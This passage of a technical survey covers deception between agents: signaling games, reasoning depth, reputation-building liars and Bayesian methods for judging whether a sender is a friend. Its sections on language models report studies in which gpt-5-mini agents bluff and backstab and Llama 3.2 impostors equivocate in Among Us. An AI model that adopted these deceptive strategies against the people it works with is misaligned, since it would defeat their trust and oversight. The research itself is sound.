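A foe with a reasoning depth of 1 expects the receiver to take its message literally, so it lies. A receiver with a depth of 2 expects that lie and believes the opposite of the message, which leaves the foe worse off than if it had sent nothing. A foe with a depth of 3 expects this reversal and tells the truth. In equilibrium, the foe lies half the time and the receiver ignores its messages, so both do as well as they would without messages.

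Another of Crawford's examples, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, is a double bluff. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a ruse and chooses that road, where Kongming catches him.

The table also shows that a foe gains by reasoning exactly one step deeper than the receiver. A foe with a depth of 3 tells a literal receiver the truth, and the receiver believes it and earns 4.7. So an agent has to know how deeply the other one reasons, which is hard to find out in a single meeting. A receiver that isn't sure can discount the message instead of reversing it. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the foe is lying, the word "left" should move its belief in "left" only from 0.5 to 0.43.

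Gmytrasiewicz argues that agents can protect themselves from liars by reasoning more deeply or planning further ahead than the liars do. Deeper reasoning may stop helping quite soon, however. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) trains agents to hide which team they belong to, and limits them to beliefs about what others believe about them. It relies on an earlier finding that agents with this much depth beat shallower ones, but that further layers add little. In one example from the game, a red player who can see the enemy general might make a move that only someone who sees the general would make. The move gives red away only if the blue player knows what red can see, so red has to consider blue's beliefs about red before making it.

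People seem to reason about their victims in a similar way. In *Designing good deception*, pairs of people played a game in which one could lie and the other tried to detect the lies. Liars limited how extreme their lies were, as they would if they expected a rational partner to reject an implausible claim. A model in which each player reasons about the other predicted the players' behaviour better than one without such reasoning.

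### A buyer that hides its preferences

An agent can also deceive through its actions. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer that likes apples and oranges to different degrees and a seller that doesn't know which it prefers. Their game has three stages:

1. The buyer walks to one of the two fruits and eats it. It gains the fruit's value to it, minus the distance walked.
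2. The seller, which saw the choice and knows both distances, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer buys one fruit. It gains the fruit's value minus the price, and the seller gets the price.

The two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. The seller initially thinks all preferences are equally likely.

A buyer with a reasoning depth of 0 treats each stage separately, so its first choice reveals a good deal about what it likes. If it walks 8 steps to an apple when an orange was only 2 steps away, the apple must be worth at least 8 to it. A seller with a depth of 1 works this out and charges just under 8. (Alon and colleagues number these levels from −1 instead of 0.)

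A buyer with a depth of 2 plans around the seller's inference. Suppose the apple is 1 step away, the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The results are easiest to see if neither side ever makes a mistake:

| First choice | Gain from the first fruit | Price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
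| Apple | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25 |

The buyer eats an apple it doesn't want so that the seller thinks it likes apples. In the simulations, where agents sometimes make mistakes, buyers with a depth of 2 took the apple whatever their preferences if it was no more than about 2 steps away. They were also less willing than simple buyers to take a distant fruit. With the apple 7 steps away, a simple buyer takes it if it is worth more than 7, but the deeper buyer takes it only if it is worth at least about 7.5, because taking it would raise the price later.

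A seller with a depth of 3 knows about the feint. When the apple is very close, the seller learns nothing from seeing the buyer take it, so it charges the same for both fruits. In the simplified example, both prices are 5 and the buyer still earns 4 in total. The seller's scepticism corrects its false belief but can't recover the information that a simple buyer would have given away. If the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the sceptical seller takes that as very strong evidence that the buyer likes it, because a buyer trying to hide its preferences would walk that far only for a fruit it really liked.

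Alon and colleagues measured how much the deeper buyer's choices revealed about its preferences and how much the sceptical seller changed its beliefs in response. Both amounts fell. A buyer with a depth of 4 had few further ways to deceive the seller, and mostly had to behave like the buyer with a depth of 2. The agents only maximized their own rewards, and nobody programmed them to deceive or to be suspicious. The deception came from combining a model of the other agent with a conflict over the price.

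*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates agents that each assume the other reasons exactly one layer less deeply than they do. This assumption makes a sceptic likely to misjudge an honest partner. In the simulations, overly cautious agents came to believe that a straightforward partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon proposes that an agent should watch for signs that its model of the other is wrong.

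### Liars among honest senders

A receiver that reasons perfectly can still lose to a liar if it doesn't know whether the sender is honest. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites evidence that some people tell the truth and others lie, whatever the payoff. The honest senders give the receiver reason to believe messages, and a liar can exploit that trust.

The invasion game shows how. Suppose most Allied commanders attack each place half the time and always announce their target truthfully. The rest are rational and lie when it pays. The Germans are rational too and know how common each kind is, but can't tell which kind they face. What a rational commander earns depends on how many others like him there are:

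| Share of commanders who are rational | Average payoff of a rational commander |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | 2 |
| 25% to 52% | 1 |
| Above 52% | 0.2 |

When rational commanders are rare, they all announce Normandy and attack Calais. The Germans still do best to believe the announcement, because it is true more than 60% of the time. When rational commanders are common, they have to mix their announcements and attacks, and the Germans learn nothing useful from the announcements. This also helps the honest commanders, who lose 1 every time if the Germans believe them but earn 0.2 on average if the Germans ignore them.

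Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, analysed the general case in which both sides include a mixture of rational and less rational players. He found two kinds of equilibrium. In one, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves. In the other, the rational players' mixed strategies protect everyone from exploitation.

Less rational players can also explain why a rational commander might prefer the smaller prize, Normandy. Suppose almost all Allied commanders act by habit: half always tell the truth, half always lie, and they attack each place equally often. Their announcements then carry no information, so rational Germans defend Calais regardless, because losing it is much worse. Other Germans believe every announcement. A rational commander who feints at Calais and attacks Normandy gets 1 against either kind of German. If he feints at Normandy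 and attacks Calais, he gets 2 against believers but −1 against rational Germans, which is better on average only if more than two thirds of the Germans are believers.

In this example, the rational Germans would have defended Calais even without the fake army, and they lose because they happen to face an unusual commander. The believers, however, are at Calais only because of the fake army. The example works only if fewer than about one commander in nine is rational. If more were rational, an apparent threat to Calais would too often mean an attack on Normandy, and rational Germans would have to defend Normandy some of the time.

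The drongos that Gmytrasiewicz mentions exploit honest signals in the same way when they make false alarm calls. If most alarms are real, an animal that hears one should run, even though it will sometimes lose a meal to a false one.

Drongos may be able to lie more often than the Allied commanders could, because ignoring a real alarm is so dangerous. Suppose an animal gives up food worth 1 by running and loses 20 by staying when there is a predator. Running is worthwhile as long as more than 5% of alarms are real. In the invasion game, the Germans stop trusting an announcement of Normandy once 40% of such announcements are false. The share of lies a receiver should tolerate depends on how much it loses by ignoring a true message compared with believing a false one.

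### Earning trust in order to spend it

A foe can also build up its credibility itself, by being honest now to make a later lie more effective.

Sobel (1985) modelled an enemy that tells the truth about small matters until it can lie about a large one. Suppose that in each of two rounds, a receiver has to guess which of two equally likely states is true. The stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, and the receiver wins it by guessing correctly and loses it otherwise. A sender that knows the state gives advice before each guess, and the receiver finds out afterwards whether the advice was true. A sender that is a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains what the receiver loses. The receiver knows that 60% of senders are friends.

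When the first stake is 1 and the second is 10, an enemy that lies straight away wins 1. The receiver then knows it is an enemy and ignores it, so it wins nothing more on average. If the enemy tells the truth first, it loses 1, but then it lies and wins 10, for a total of 9. In general, telling the truth first is the better strategy if the later stake is more than twice the earlier one.

All the enemies therefore tell the truth about the small matter, so a sender that has done so still has only a 60% probability of being a friend. The receiver does best to believe the second message too, even though a perfect record on small matters is no evidence of friendship if enemies have just as much reason to keep one.

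The record becomes more useful when friends are rarer. Suppose only 30% of senders are friends. If all the enemies told the truth at first, the receiver would have no reason to believe the second message, so the enemies would gain nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, 57% of the enemies lie straight away and the others wait. Because some enemies lie about the small matter, a truthful message about it raises the probability that the sender is a friend from 30% to 50%.

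*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019) turns Sobel's model into a game for human players, in which the same sender and receiver play together for twenty periods. The receiver uses each message to decide what to do now and to judge what kind of sender it has, which helps it interpret later messages. A sender that understands this second use can tell the truth now so that the receiver will believe a later lie.

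### Language models that announce attacks

Researchers have also looked for deception among language models in games that reward it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents, all run by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, compete for up to 40 turns. Each agent builds industry and military forces and may attack one neighbour per turn. If the attacker is stronger, it takes some of the loser's industry. Industry and military forces also use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The agents' interests are therefore opposed in battle, but they all need the biosphere to last.

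The researchers also deceived the agents, who thought that green industry could restore the biosphere when it could only slow the damage. In most of the main runs, each agent could announce whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and counted three kinds of lie:

- A *bluff* is a threat that the agent doesn't carry out.
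- A *diversion* names one target, but the agent attacks another.
- A *backstab* promises peace, but the agent attacks.

When the prompt didn't mention that lying was allowed, 44% of announcements were false. When it explicitly allowed lying, the rate rose to 65%. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34% of all announcements, while bluffs rose from about a quarter to about 30%. Backstabs stayed between 0.4% and 2%. Giving agents a record of how truthful their neighbours had been left the overall rate of false announcements about the same but made backstabs even rarer.

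These rates probably overstate how much the agents deceived each other. An agent announces its move a turn before it acts, so it counts as a liar even if it honestly changes its mind, for example because a neighbour has built up its army. The rise after the prompt permitted lying is better evidence that some of the lies were deliberate, although mentioning lying may itself have encouraged it. The low rate of backstabs is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of all announcements. If the agents seldom promised peace, they could have broken most of those promises and still had a low backstab rate.

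The biosphere ran out in 40% of runs without announcements and 7% of runs with them. But with announcements, the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and the average number of attacks rose from 303 to 334. Survival was higher when agents were allowed to lie. It rose from 26% to 40% when agents had no record of their neighbours' truthfulness, and from 32% to 47% when they did. These results are for whole groups, so they don't show whether agents that lied gained more than those that didn't.

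Bhandary and colleagues then told the agents how much of the biosphere was left. They compared five runs with this information and five without it, at both a low and a high starting level. All the agents were allowed to lie and had a record of their neighbours' truthfulness. The information didn't make them more honest, and the share of false announcements stayed between 65% and 70%. The paper's introduction mentions a fall in lying, but the detailed results don't show one. The agents did lie differently when they had the information, using fewer diversions and more bluffs at both starting levels.

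When the biosphere started out large, agents given the information preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for uninformed agents, perhaps because the informed agents could see plenty left. When it started out small, informed agents attacked each other less, with 223 attacks compared with 284 among uninformed agents, but the biosphere still ran out every time.

### Language models with hidden roles

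In the game *Among Us*, the receivers know that some players are foes but not which ones. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting out all the impostors. The impostors kill crewmates in secret and win once they equal the crewmates in number. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players talk and then vote on whether to eject someone. Impostors therefore need to sound like crewmates, just as the rational Allied commanders needed to sound like honest ones.

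Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. They used another language model, Gemini, to classify the players' statements. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini's labels for types of deception matched human judges' labels 86% of the time, and the two human judges agreed with each other 73% of the time.

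The impostors seldom lied outright. Among statements classified as deceptive, 91.2% were *equivocation*, meaning vague or noncommittal talk such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Another 2.2% were false claims, and 0.7% left out something important. Gemini couldn't classify the rest. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training makes models less likely to state falsehoods but does little to stop them from being evasive.

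Impostors won more often than crewmates, but no type of deception predicted who won. The estimated odds of winning were 18% lower for each additional false claim, but that difference could easily be chance. The odds were unchanged for each additional evasive statement. The amount players talked also made almost no difference. Crewmates did better when they ejected more players and worse when there were more impostors.

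Probably not all of the evasive talk was deception in the sense used here. Equivocation was the most common category for both crewmates and impostors. Crewmates had no role to hide, so some of it may just be how Llama 3.2 talks. Evasive statements were more common in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

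The lack of any effect on winning resembles the zero-sum result, in which talk achieves nothing because receivers know not to rely on it. A simpler explanation is that these players weren't good at using conversation. About 98% of what they said was a suggestion or instruction, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", which gives other players little evidence about who the impostor is. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and a more capable model might be better at both lying and questioning others. Language models do sometimes make specific false statements, as when gpt-5-mini named one target in the biosphere game and attacked another.

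## Inferring from messages and observations whether the sender is a friend

Suppose a receiver hears a tiger growl on the right, but the sender reports a growl on the left. One of them may have misheard, or the sender may be lying. The receiver's beliefs about the tiger and about the sender should both depend on which explanation is right, so it has to update them together.

### One update for two questions

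In the simplest case, the sender knows exactly where the tiger is. A friend always tells the truth and a foe always lies. The receiver hears correctly 85% of the time, thinks 60% of senders are friends, and has no idea where the tiger is. It can apply Bayes' rule to each combination of state and sender:

P(state, sender | growl, message) ∝ P(growl | state) × P(message | state, sender) × P(state) × P(sender)

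Suppose the growl comes from the left and the sender says "left":

| Tiger | Sender | Prior | Chance of this growl | Chance of this message | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Friend | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.255 |
| Left | Foe | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Friend | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Foe | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 0.285, so the probability that the sender is a friend is 0.255 / 0.285, or 0.89. The probability that the tiger is on the left is also 0.89, because this sender is a friend exactly when its message is true.

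If the growl had come from the right, both probabilities would be 0.21. The growl alone would make the receiver 85% sure that the tiger was on the right, and the conflicting message would lower this to 79%. The receiver's trust in the sender would fall much further, from 60% to 21%.

A receiver that answers the two questions one after the other can reason in a circle. When the growl and the message agree, it might use the message to become 89% sure of the tiger's position, then count that position as new evidence that the message was true. This would raise its trust in the sender to 0.93, although the message can't be evidence of its own truth.

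### Learning about the sender first

Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, work through a case in which the receiver starts with no reason to trust or distrust the sender. The sender's *reliability* is the probability that its message matches the state, and it may be 0, 0.5 or 1. The receiver considers the three values equally likely, and its own observations are correct 85% of the time. In terms of the tiger, it hears a growl on the left and gets the message "left":

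| Tiger | Reliability | Growl × message | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.85 × 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.85 × 0.5 | 0.283 |
| Left | 1 | 0.85 × 1 | 0.567 |
| Right | 0 | 0.15 × 1 | 0.100 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.15 × 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Right | 1 | 0.15 × 0 | 0 |

Adding up the rows for each reliability gives a probability of 0.10 that the sender is always wrong, 0.33 that it is right half the time and 0.57 that it is always right. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, the same as after the growl alone. Reliabilities of 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start, so the message "left" was equally likely whichever side the tiger was on. The message therefore carried no information about the tiger, but the receiver could learn about the sender by comparing it with the growl.

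After the tiger moves to a new random position, the receiver can still use what it has learned about the sender. If the same sender now says "left", the receiver raises its belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.73 before hearing a growl. A growl from the left then raises this belief to 0.94, whereas the growl alone would have raised it to 0.85.

If the message and the growl had disagreed in the first round, the probabilities for reliabilities of 0 and 1 would have swapped. The next "left" message would then have lowered the receiver's belief in "left" to 0.27.

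If the tiger never moves, the receiver's belief about where it is depends only on the growls the receiver hears, however many messages arrive. This is because any series of messages from an honest sender with the tiger on the left is just as likely from a liar with the tiger on the right.

### The full update

In most situations, the sender doesn't know the state for certain and chooses its messages for a reason. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, added messages to the interactive POMDP to cover this, and Gmytrasiewicz gave the proofs a year later. The result is the *communicative interactive POMDP*. The receiver, agent *i*, holds beliefs about pairs (*s*, *θ*), where *s* is the state and *θ* is a complete model of the sender, agent *j*, including its beliefs, sensors and rewards. After one step, its new belief is

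*b′(s′, θ′)* ∝ Σ *b(s, θ)* × *P(m, aⱼ | θ)* × *T(s′ | s, a)* × *Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a)* × *Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, a)* × *τ*

The sum runs over everything the receiver can't see: the old state, the old model of the sender, the sender's action *aⱼ* and the sender's observation *oⱼ*. The letter *a* stands for both agents' actions together.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b(s, θ)* | The receiver's belief before this step |
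| *P(m, aⱼ \| θ)* | How likely a sender with this model was to send message *m* and take action *aⱼ* |
| *T(s′ \| s, a)* | How likely the actions were to turn the old state into the new one |
| *Oᵢ(oᵢ \| s′, a)* | How likely the receiver was to observe what it did |
| *Oⱼ(oⱼ \| s′, a)* | How likely the sender was to observe *oⱼ* |
| *τ* | 1 if the sender's old belief, its action and observation, and the messages would lead it to the new belief in *θ′*, and 0 otherwise |

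The message appears in *P(m, aⱼ | θ)* but not in *T*, because sending a message doesn't move the tiger. Given what the sender believes and wants, the message doesn't depend on the state, so it is evidence about the tiger only through what it reveals about the sender's beliefs.

The sender chose its message one step before the receiver gets it, so the receiver compares the message with the sender's belief at that earlier step. The receiver then uses *τ* to work out how the sender's belief has changed since, including any change caused by the receiver's own last message. This keeps the receiver from counting its own growls again when the sender's reports reflect them.

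Gmytrasiewicz also proves that, as in an ordinary POMDP, the new belief contains all the useful information from the past, so the receiver doesn't have to remember old messages. The formula assumes that messages arrive intact. If they might not, the receiver also needs the probability of each message the sender could have sent, given the one that arrived.

### Predicting what each kind of sender would say

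The sender's message and action follow the same softmax rule as before, now applied to pairs:

*P(m, aⱼ | θ)* = exp(*λU(m, aⱼ)*) / Σ exp(*λU(m′, a′)*)

where *U* now includes later rewards and *λ* is still how reliably the sender picks the best option. The sum covers every pair it could choose.

The one-move tiger game with a foe shows what this predicts. A receiver that believes the message earns 4.7 on average if the sender tells the truth and −12.2 if it lies. A friend gets the same rewards as the receiver, so it gains 16.9 by being truthful, while a foe gains 16.9 by lying. With *λ* = 0.1, the friend tells the truth with probability 0.84 and the foe with probability 0.16. But this holds only if both expect the receiver to believe them:

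| What the sender expects the receiver to do | Friend tells the truth | Foe tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the message | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Ignore the message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reverse the message | 0.16 | 0.84 |

If the sender expects the receiver to ignore it, nothing it says can reveal whether it is a friend. If the sender expects the receiver to believe the opposite of what it says, a truthful sender is more likely to be a foe. The receiver therefore has to consider what the sender wants and how the sender expects it to react.

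How much a message reveals about the sender also depends on the size of the rewards. If both kinds of sender expect the receiver to believe them, a message that turns out to be true multiplies the odds that the sender is a friend by 5.4 in this game. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, it would multiply the odds by only 1.2, because a foe would have less reason to lie.

A simpler rule comes from Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*. The sender chooses each message with a probability proportional to

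P(truth | message)^*α*

where P(truth | message) is how strongly the sender expects the receiver to believe the truth after that message. A helpful sender has *α* = 1, a careless one 0 and a hostile one −1. Suppose there are two possible messages, and the receiver would give the truth a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. The helpful sender picks the clearer message 80% of the time, the careless one 50% and the hostile one 20%. This is the softmax rule with the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so a negative *α* simply reverses what the sender wants.

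### Adding a foe to the possible senders

In Gmytrasiewicz's model, the sender's *frame* is everything about it except its beliefs, including its sensors, possible actions and rewards. To allow for the sender being a foe, the receiver adds a second frame with hostile rewards and gives it some prior probability. The receiver then applies the same update to both frames and needs no separate test for lying.

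In Gmytrasiewicz's example with 60% hearing accuracy, *i* has heard two growls from the left and believes "left" with probability 0.69. *j*'s first report, of 0.6, raises that belief to 0.77. This update assumes that *j* is a friend, but *j* might be a foe that heard the growl on the right and is trying to get *i* to open the wrong door. Gmytrasiewicz points out that a foe would have a motive to do this, because it models *i* as a literal and possibly gullible receiver.

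Gmytrasiewicz doesn't calculate this case, but we can if we assume that a foe always reports the opposite of what it heard. Suppose *i* initially gives a 10% probability to *j* being a foe:

- A friend would send this report if it heard the growl on the left. Given *i*'s own two growls, the probability of that is 0.54.
- A foe would send it if it heard the growl on the right, which has a probability of 0.46.
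- The probability that *j* is a friend therefore rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.
- The belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.76, compared with 0.77 without any suspicion.

A little suspicion hardly affects how useful the message is, but when both agents hear so poorly, one matching report is very weak evidence that the sender is a friend. If *i* thought a friend and a foe were equally likely, the report would leave *i*'s belief about the tiger at 0.69.

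A receiver that assigns zero probability to the sender being a foe can never discover that it is one, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. It has to attribute every false message to the sender's bad hearing. If it also assumes that friends always report their exact beliefs, it won't be able to explain some messages. For example, a sender that has heard a single growl can only have a belief of 0.6 or 0.4. If it reports 0.9, the receiver can tell that the sender isn't reporting its belief, even if the receiver has heard nothing itself.

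The update also assumes that frames stay fixed. The receiver can revise its belief about whether the sender is a friend, but it doesn't consider that a friend might become a foe, for instance after someone hacks the sender. To handle this, the model would need to include, at each step, a probability that the frame changes.

### A receiver that only counts

An agent at the lowest layer of reasoning has no model of the sender's rewards. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz show how it can still learn to use messages by counting how often it gets each one in each state. It predicts the next message with

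*P(m | s)* = (times *m* came in state *s* + 1) / (all messages in state *s* + number of possible messages)

The agent can receive four messages. Three give a range for the probability of a state, and the fourth is silence. With no experience, the agent expects each message a quarter of the time in either state. If it then receives the same message in 9 of 10 rounds with the tiger on the left, it estimates that message's probability when the tiger is on the left as 10/14, or about 0.71.

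The receiver can't see where the tiger is, so it doesn't know which state's count to increase. It treats the counts as part of the hidden state and keeps a probability for each combination of a state and a table of counts. The number of possible tables grows quickly, so Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz also give an approximate method called a *particle filter*. The filter keeps a limited sample of combinations, weights each by how well it predicted the latest observation and message, and then draws a new sample in which combinations with higher weights appear more often. Averaged over 100 runs, the results came closer to the exact update as the sample grew.

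This receiver learns what messages mean from how they correlate with its own observations. It will learn to reverse a consistent liar's messages without considering that the sender is lying.

In one experiment, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz gave the sender a random probability for each message in each state. With both the exact and the approximate update, the receiver's estimates were close to the true probabilities after 30 steps. In another experiment, the agent listened at every step and always got the same message. It became more certain than an agent that got no messages at every level of hearing accuracy they tried, and at every level of *transition noise* (the chance that the tiger moves while the agent is listening).

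Greater certainty isn't necessarily an improvement, though, because the experiment measured how spread out the belief was, not how accurate it was. An unchanging message probably increases certainty because it suggests that the tiger hasn't moved, so the receiver can keep relying on old growls. If a foe repeated the same message after the tiger had moved, the receiver would be too sure of an outdated belief.

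Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz acknowledge that a more sophisticated sender might exploit this receiver by *bait and switch*, being honest until the receiver relies on it and then lying. They leave this for later study. Under the counting rule, the longer the sender has been honest, the more lies it can tell before the receiver stops believing it. Suppose there are two messages, the receiver finds out after each round where the tiger was, and we count only rounds with the tiger on the left. After 20 true messages, the receiver's expected probability that the next will be true is 21/22, or about 0.95. If the sender then always lies, this estimate falls to 0.66 after 10 lies and 0.5 after 20.

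A receiver that considers only "always honest" and "almost always lying" senders has a similar problem, because old true messages can outweigh new lies. The full model does better if the senders it considers include a foe that plans ahead. The softmax rule includes later rewards, so the receiver can predict that such a foe will tell the truth while little is at stake.

### How many rounds it takes

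A receiver learns about the sender by comparing messages with its own evidence. Without that evidence, it can't tell a sender that always tells the truth from one that always lies if the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. If the tiger moves at random, both senders will say "left" about half the time. If the tiger stays put, both will repeat the same word, so the receiver can rule out only a sender that chooses its messages at random.

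The receiver can judge the sender without hearing growls if it knows that one state is more common. If the tiger is on the left 80% of the time, an honest sender says "left" in 80% of rounds and a liar in 20%. Knowing how often the tiger is on the left is as useful for judging the sender as hearing a growl that is 80% accurate.

Now suppose the tiger moves to a random side each round, and the receiver hears one growl and gets one message. It starts with equal odds on a friend that reports what it heard and a foe that reports the opposite. If the receiver's accuracy is *r* and the sender's is *q*, a friend's message matches the receiver's growl with probability

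*c* = *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

A foe's message matches it with probability 1 − *c*. Each match multiplies the odds of a friend by *c* / (1 − *c*), and each mismatch divides them by the same amount. If the sender is a friend, the logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by (2*c* − 1) ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) per round. To reach odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% certainty, it has to grow by ln 20, which is about 3. Dividing 3 by the average growth gives the approximate number of rounds:

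| Receiver's accuracy | Sender's accuracy | A friend's message matches | A foe's message matches | Rounds to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 85% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 74.5% | 25.5% | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 37 |
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 57% | 43% | 76 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 52% | 48% | 940 |

These are averages. In the top row, two matches in a row already give odds of 32 to 1, while a mismatch delays the result. Identifying a foe takes the same number of rounds as identifying a friend, because the two cases are symmetric.

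The last row is so high because the agents' errors combine. Each agent is right only 10 percentage points more often than chance, so a friend's message matches the receiver's growl only 2 points more often than chance. When accuracy is this low, halving either agent's advantage over chance makes it take about four times as long to infer whether the sender is a friend.

The receiver needs far fewer rounds to infer whether the sender is a friend if the tiger stays in one place. By the same measure, two agents with 60% accuracy need roughly 60 rounds instead of 940. The receiver gradually learns where the tiger is from the growls it hears, and which side the sender usually names, so it can compare two fairly reliable totals. If the tiger moves, the receiver has to compare one unreliable growl with another every round.

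The number of rounds also depends on the prior. If only 1 sender in 100 is a foe, a receiver with 85% accuracy facing a perfectly informed sender needs about 6 rounds instead of 2.5 to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the sender is a foe.

A foe can make itself harder to recognize by lying only half the time. Its messages then match the growls the receiver hears in 50% of rounds. If the receiver hears with 85% accuracy, a perfectly informed friend's messages match in 85% of rounds, and the receiver needs about 11 rounds to recognize the friend. With 60% accuracy, it needs about 150 rounds.

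### Senders the receiver can't tell apart

More rounds don't help the receiver tell a friend from a foe if both send the same messages equally often in every state. Suppose a friend hears correctly 60% of the time and always reports what it heard, while a foe hears correctly 85% of the time but reports the opposite of what it heard in about 36% of rounds. Both send a true message 60% of the time. If the foe's lies are spread evenly over the rounds, the receiver can never distinguish the two by how often their messages are true.

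The receiver needs other evidence to tell whether the sender is a friend, such as separate knowledge of how well the sender hears. It can also look at when the false messages occur. Under the softmax rule, a foe lies more often when it has more to gain, while a friend's hearing errors should not depend on the stakes. But the receiver has to see enough high-stakes rounds to notice the difference, and each one gives a foe a chance to do damage.

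The sender's actions can also reveal that it is lying. If it says that the tiger is on the left and then opens the left-hand door, it probably doesn't believe its own message. This works even if the receiver hears no growls, provided that the receiver can see which door the sender opens and the sender wants to avoid the tiger. The full update accounts for this because it predicts messages and actions together, and the receiver's observations may depend on both agents' actions.

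A patient foe such as Sobel's sends the same messages as a friend until it lies. Other deceivers stick to true statements. Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven situations in which they had a motive to deceive. In one of them, a man has won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students told the full truth in 37% of cases and chose a true but misleading answer, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", in another 37%. They gave uninformative answers in 15% and lied outright in 10%. A receiver that only checked whether statements were true would mistake most of these deceivers for friends.

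To do better, the receiver has to ask why the sender chose this message over the others it could have sent. Ransom and colleagues studied this in a game between a pirate and an explorer. Both see four maps, but only the pirate knows which one shows where the treasure is buried. The pirate has to reveal a few spots that contain treasure, but can choose spots that make a wrong map look right.

In the model, the explorer infers the correct map and the pirate's motives together. A hint that seems to point clearly to one map makes the pirate look helpful, so the explorer relies on the hint more. This inference should protect the explorer, but it can also make a well-chosen hint more misleading. The model predicts that a pirate facing a trusting explorer will prefer misleading hints, unless those hints rule out too many of the wrong maps. If the explorer is sure the pirate is hostile, an uninformative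 hint is better for the pirate.

People playing the pirate broadly behaved this way. In an experiment with 76 adults, they chose misleading hints more often when the explorer expected a hint from a teammate rather than an opponent. In both this experiment and an earlier one with 120 students, they chose misleading hints less often when the hints ruled out more maps.

Students in the earlier experiment were told only how many of the six possible senders were deceivers, and had to infer the explorer's suspicions from that. Raising this number from one to five had no clear effect on their choices. They may not have noticed the number, or may have found the inference too hard. The explorer was hypothetical in both experiments, so the results show how deceivers allow for suspicion, not how well real receivers identify deceivers.

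### Computing the update

To calculate the full update, the receiver must solve a planning problem for each possible sender. The softmax rule requires the value of every message and action the sender could have chosen, including those it would rarely choose. If a message is either a whole percentage from 0 to 100 or silence, an agent with three actions has 306 combinations of message and action to consider at each step. Each possible sender may also have its own models of the receiver, and each layer that adds a hostile version doubles the number of models.

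Gmytrasiewicz shows that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can solve every case exactly. Approximate solutions are still possible. With a discount of 0.9 per step and rewards between -100 and 100, the standard method of repeatedly improving a plan gets within 1 point of the best value after about 73 rounds. The difficulty is that each round takes a lot of computation, because it has to cover beliefs about the state, the sender, and the sender's own beliefs.

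In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Kakarlapudi reduces the computation with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The agent simulates a limited number of possible futures, mostly those that follow from the choices that have done best so far. It also models only the agents it can talk to. It updates its beliefs about each sender separately, and when a message arrives, it gives more weight to the models of that sender that would have sent it. For example, if a firefighter reports that it has run out of suppressant, its teammates give more weight to models in which it is about to leave for a refill.

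All these methods must specify how the simplest receiver reacts to messages. If it ignores them, a sender one layer up has no reason to send any, and agents at higher layers have no reason to expect any. Kakarlapudi avoids this by having the receiver at the lowest layer translate each message directly into a prediction of what the sender will do.

Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz describe an earlier solver, from 2021, in which they instead gave the simplest receiver a fixed table of how likely each message is in each state. They assumed that this receiver is gullible, and demonstrated the solver in both cooperative and deceptive scenarios. A gullible receiver gives friends a reason to send messages and foes a reason to lie. But because its table is fixed, it can't learn from a foe's false messages, so a foe that plans against it will expect lies to keep working. A foe can't rely on this against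 the receiver that learns by counting, although that receiver is still open to bait and switch.

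## Detecting deception without a correct model of the sender

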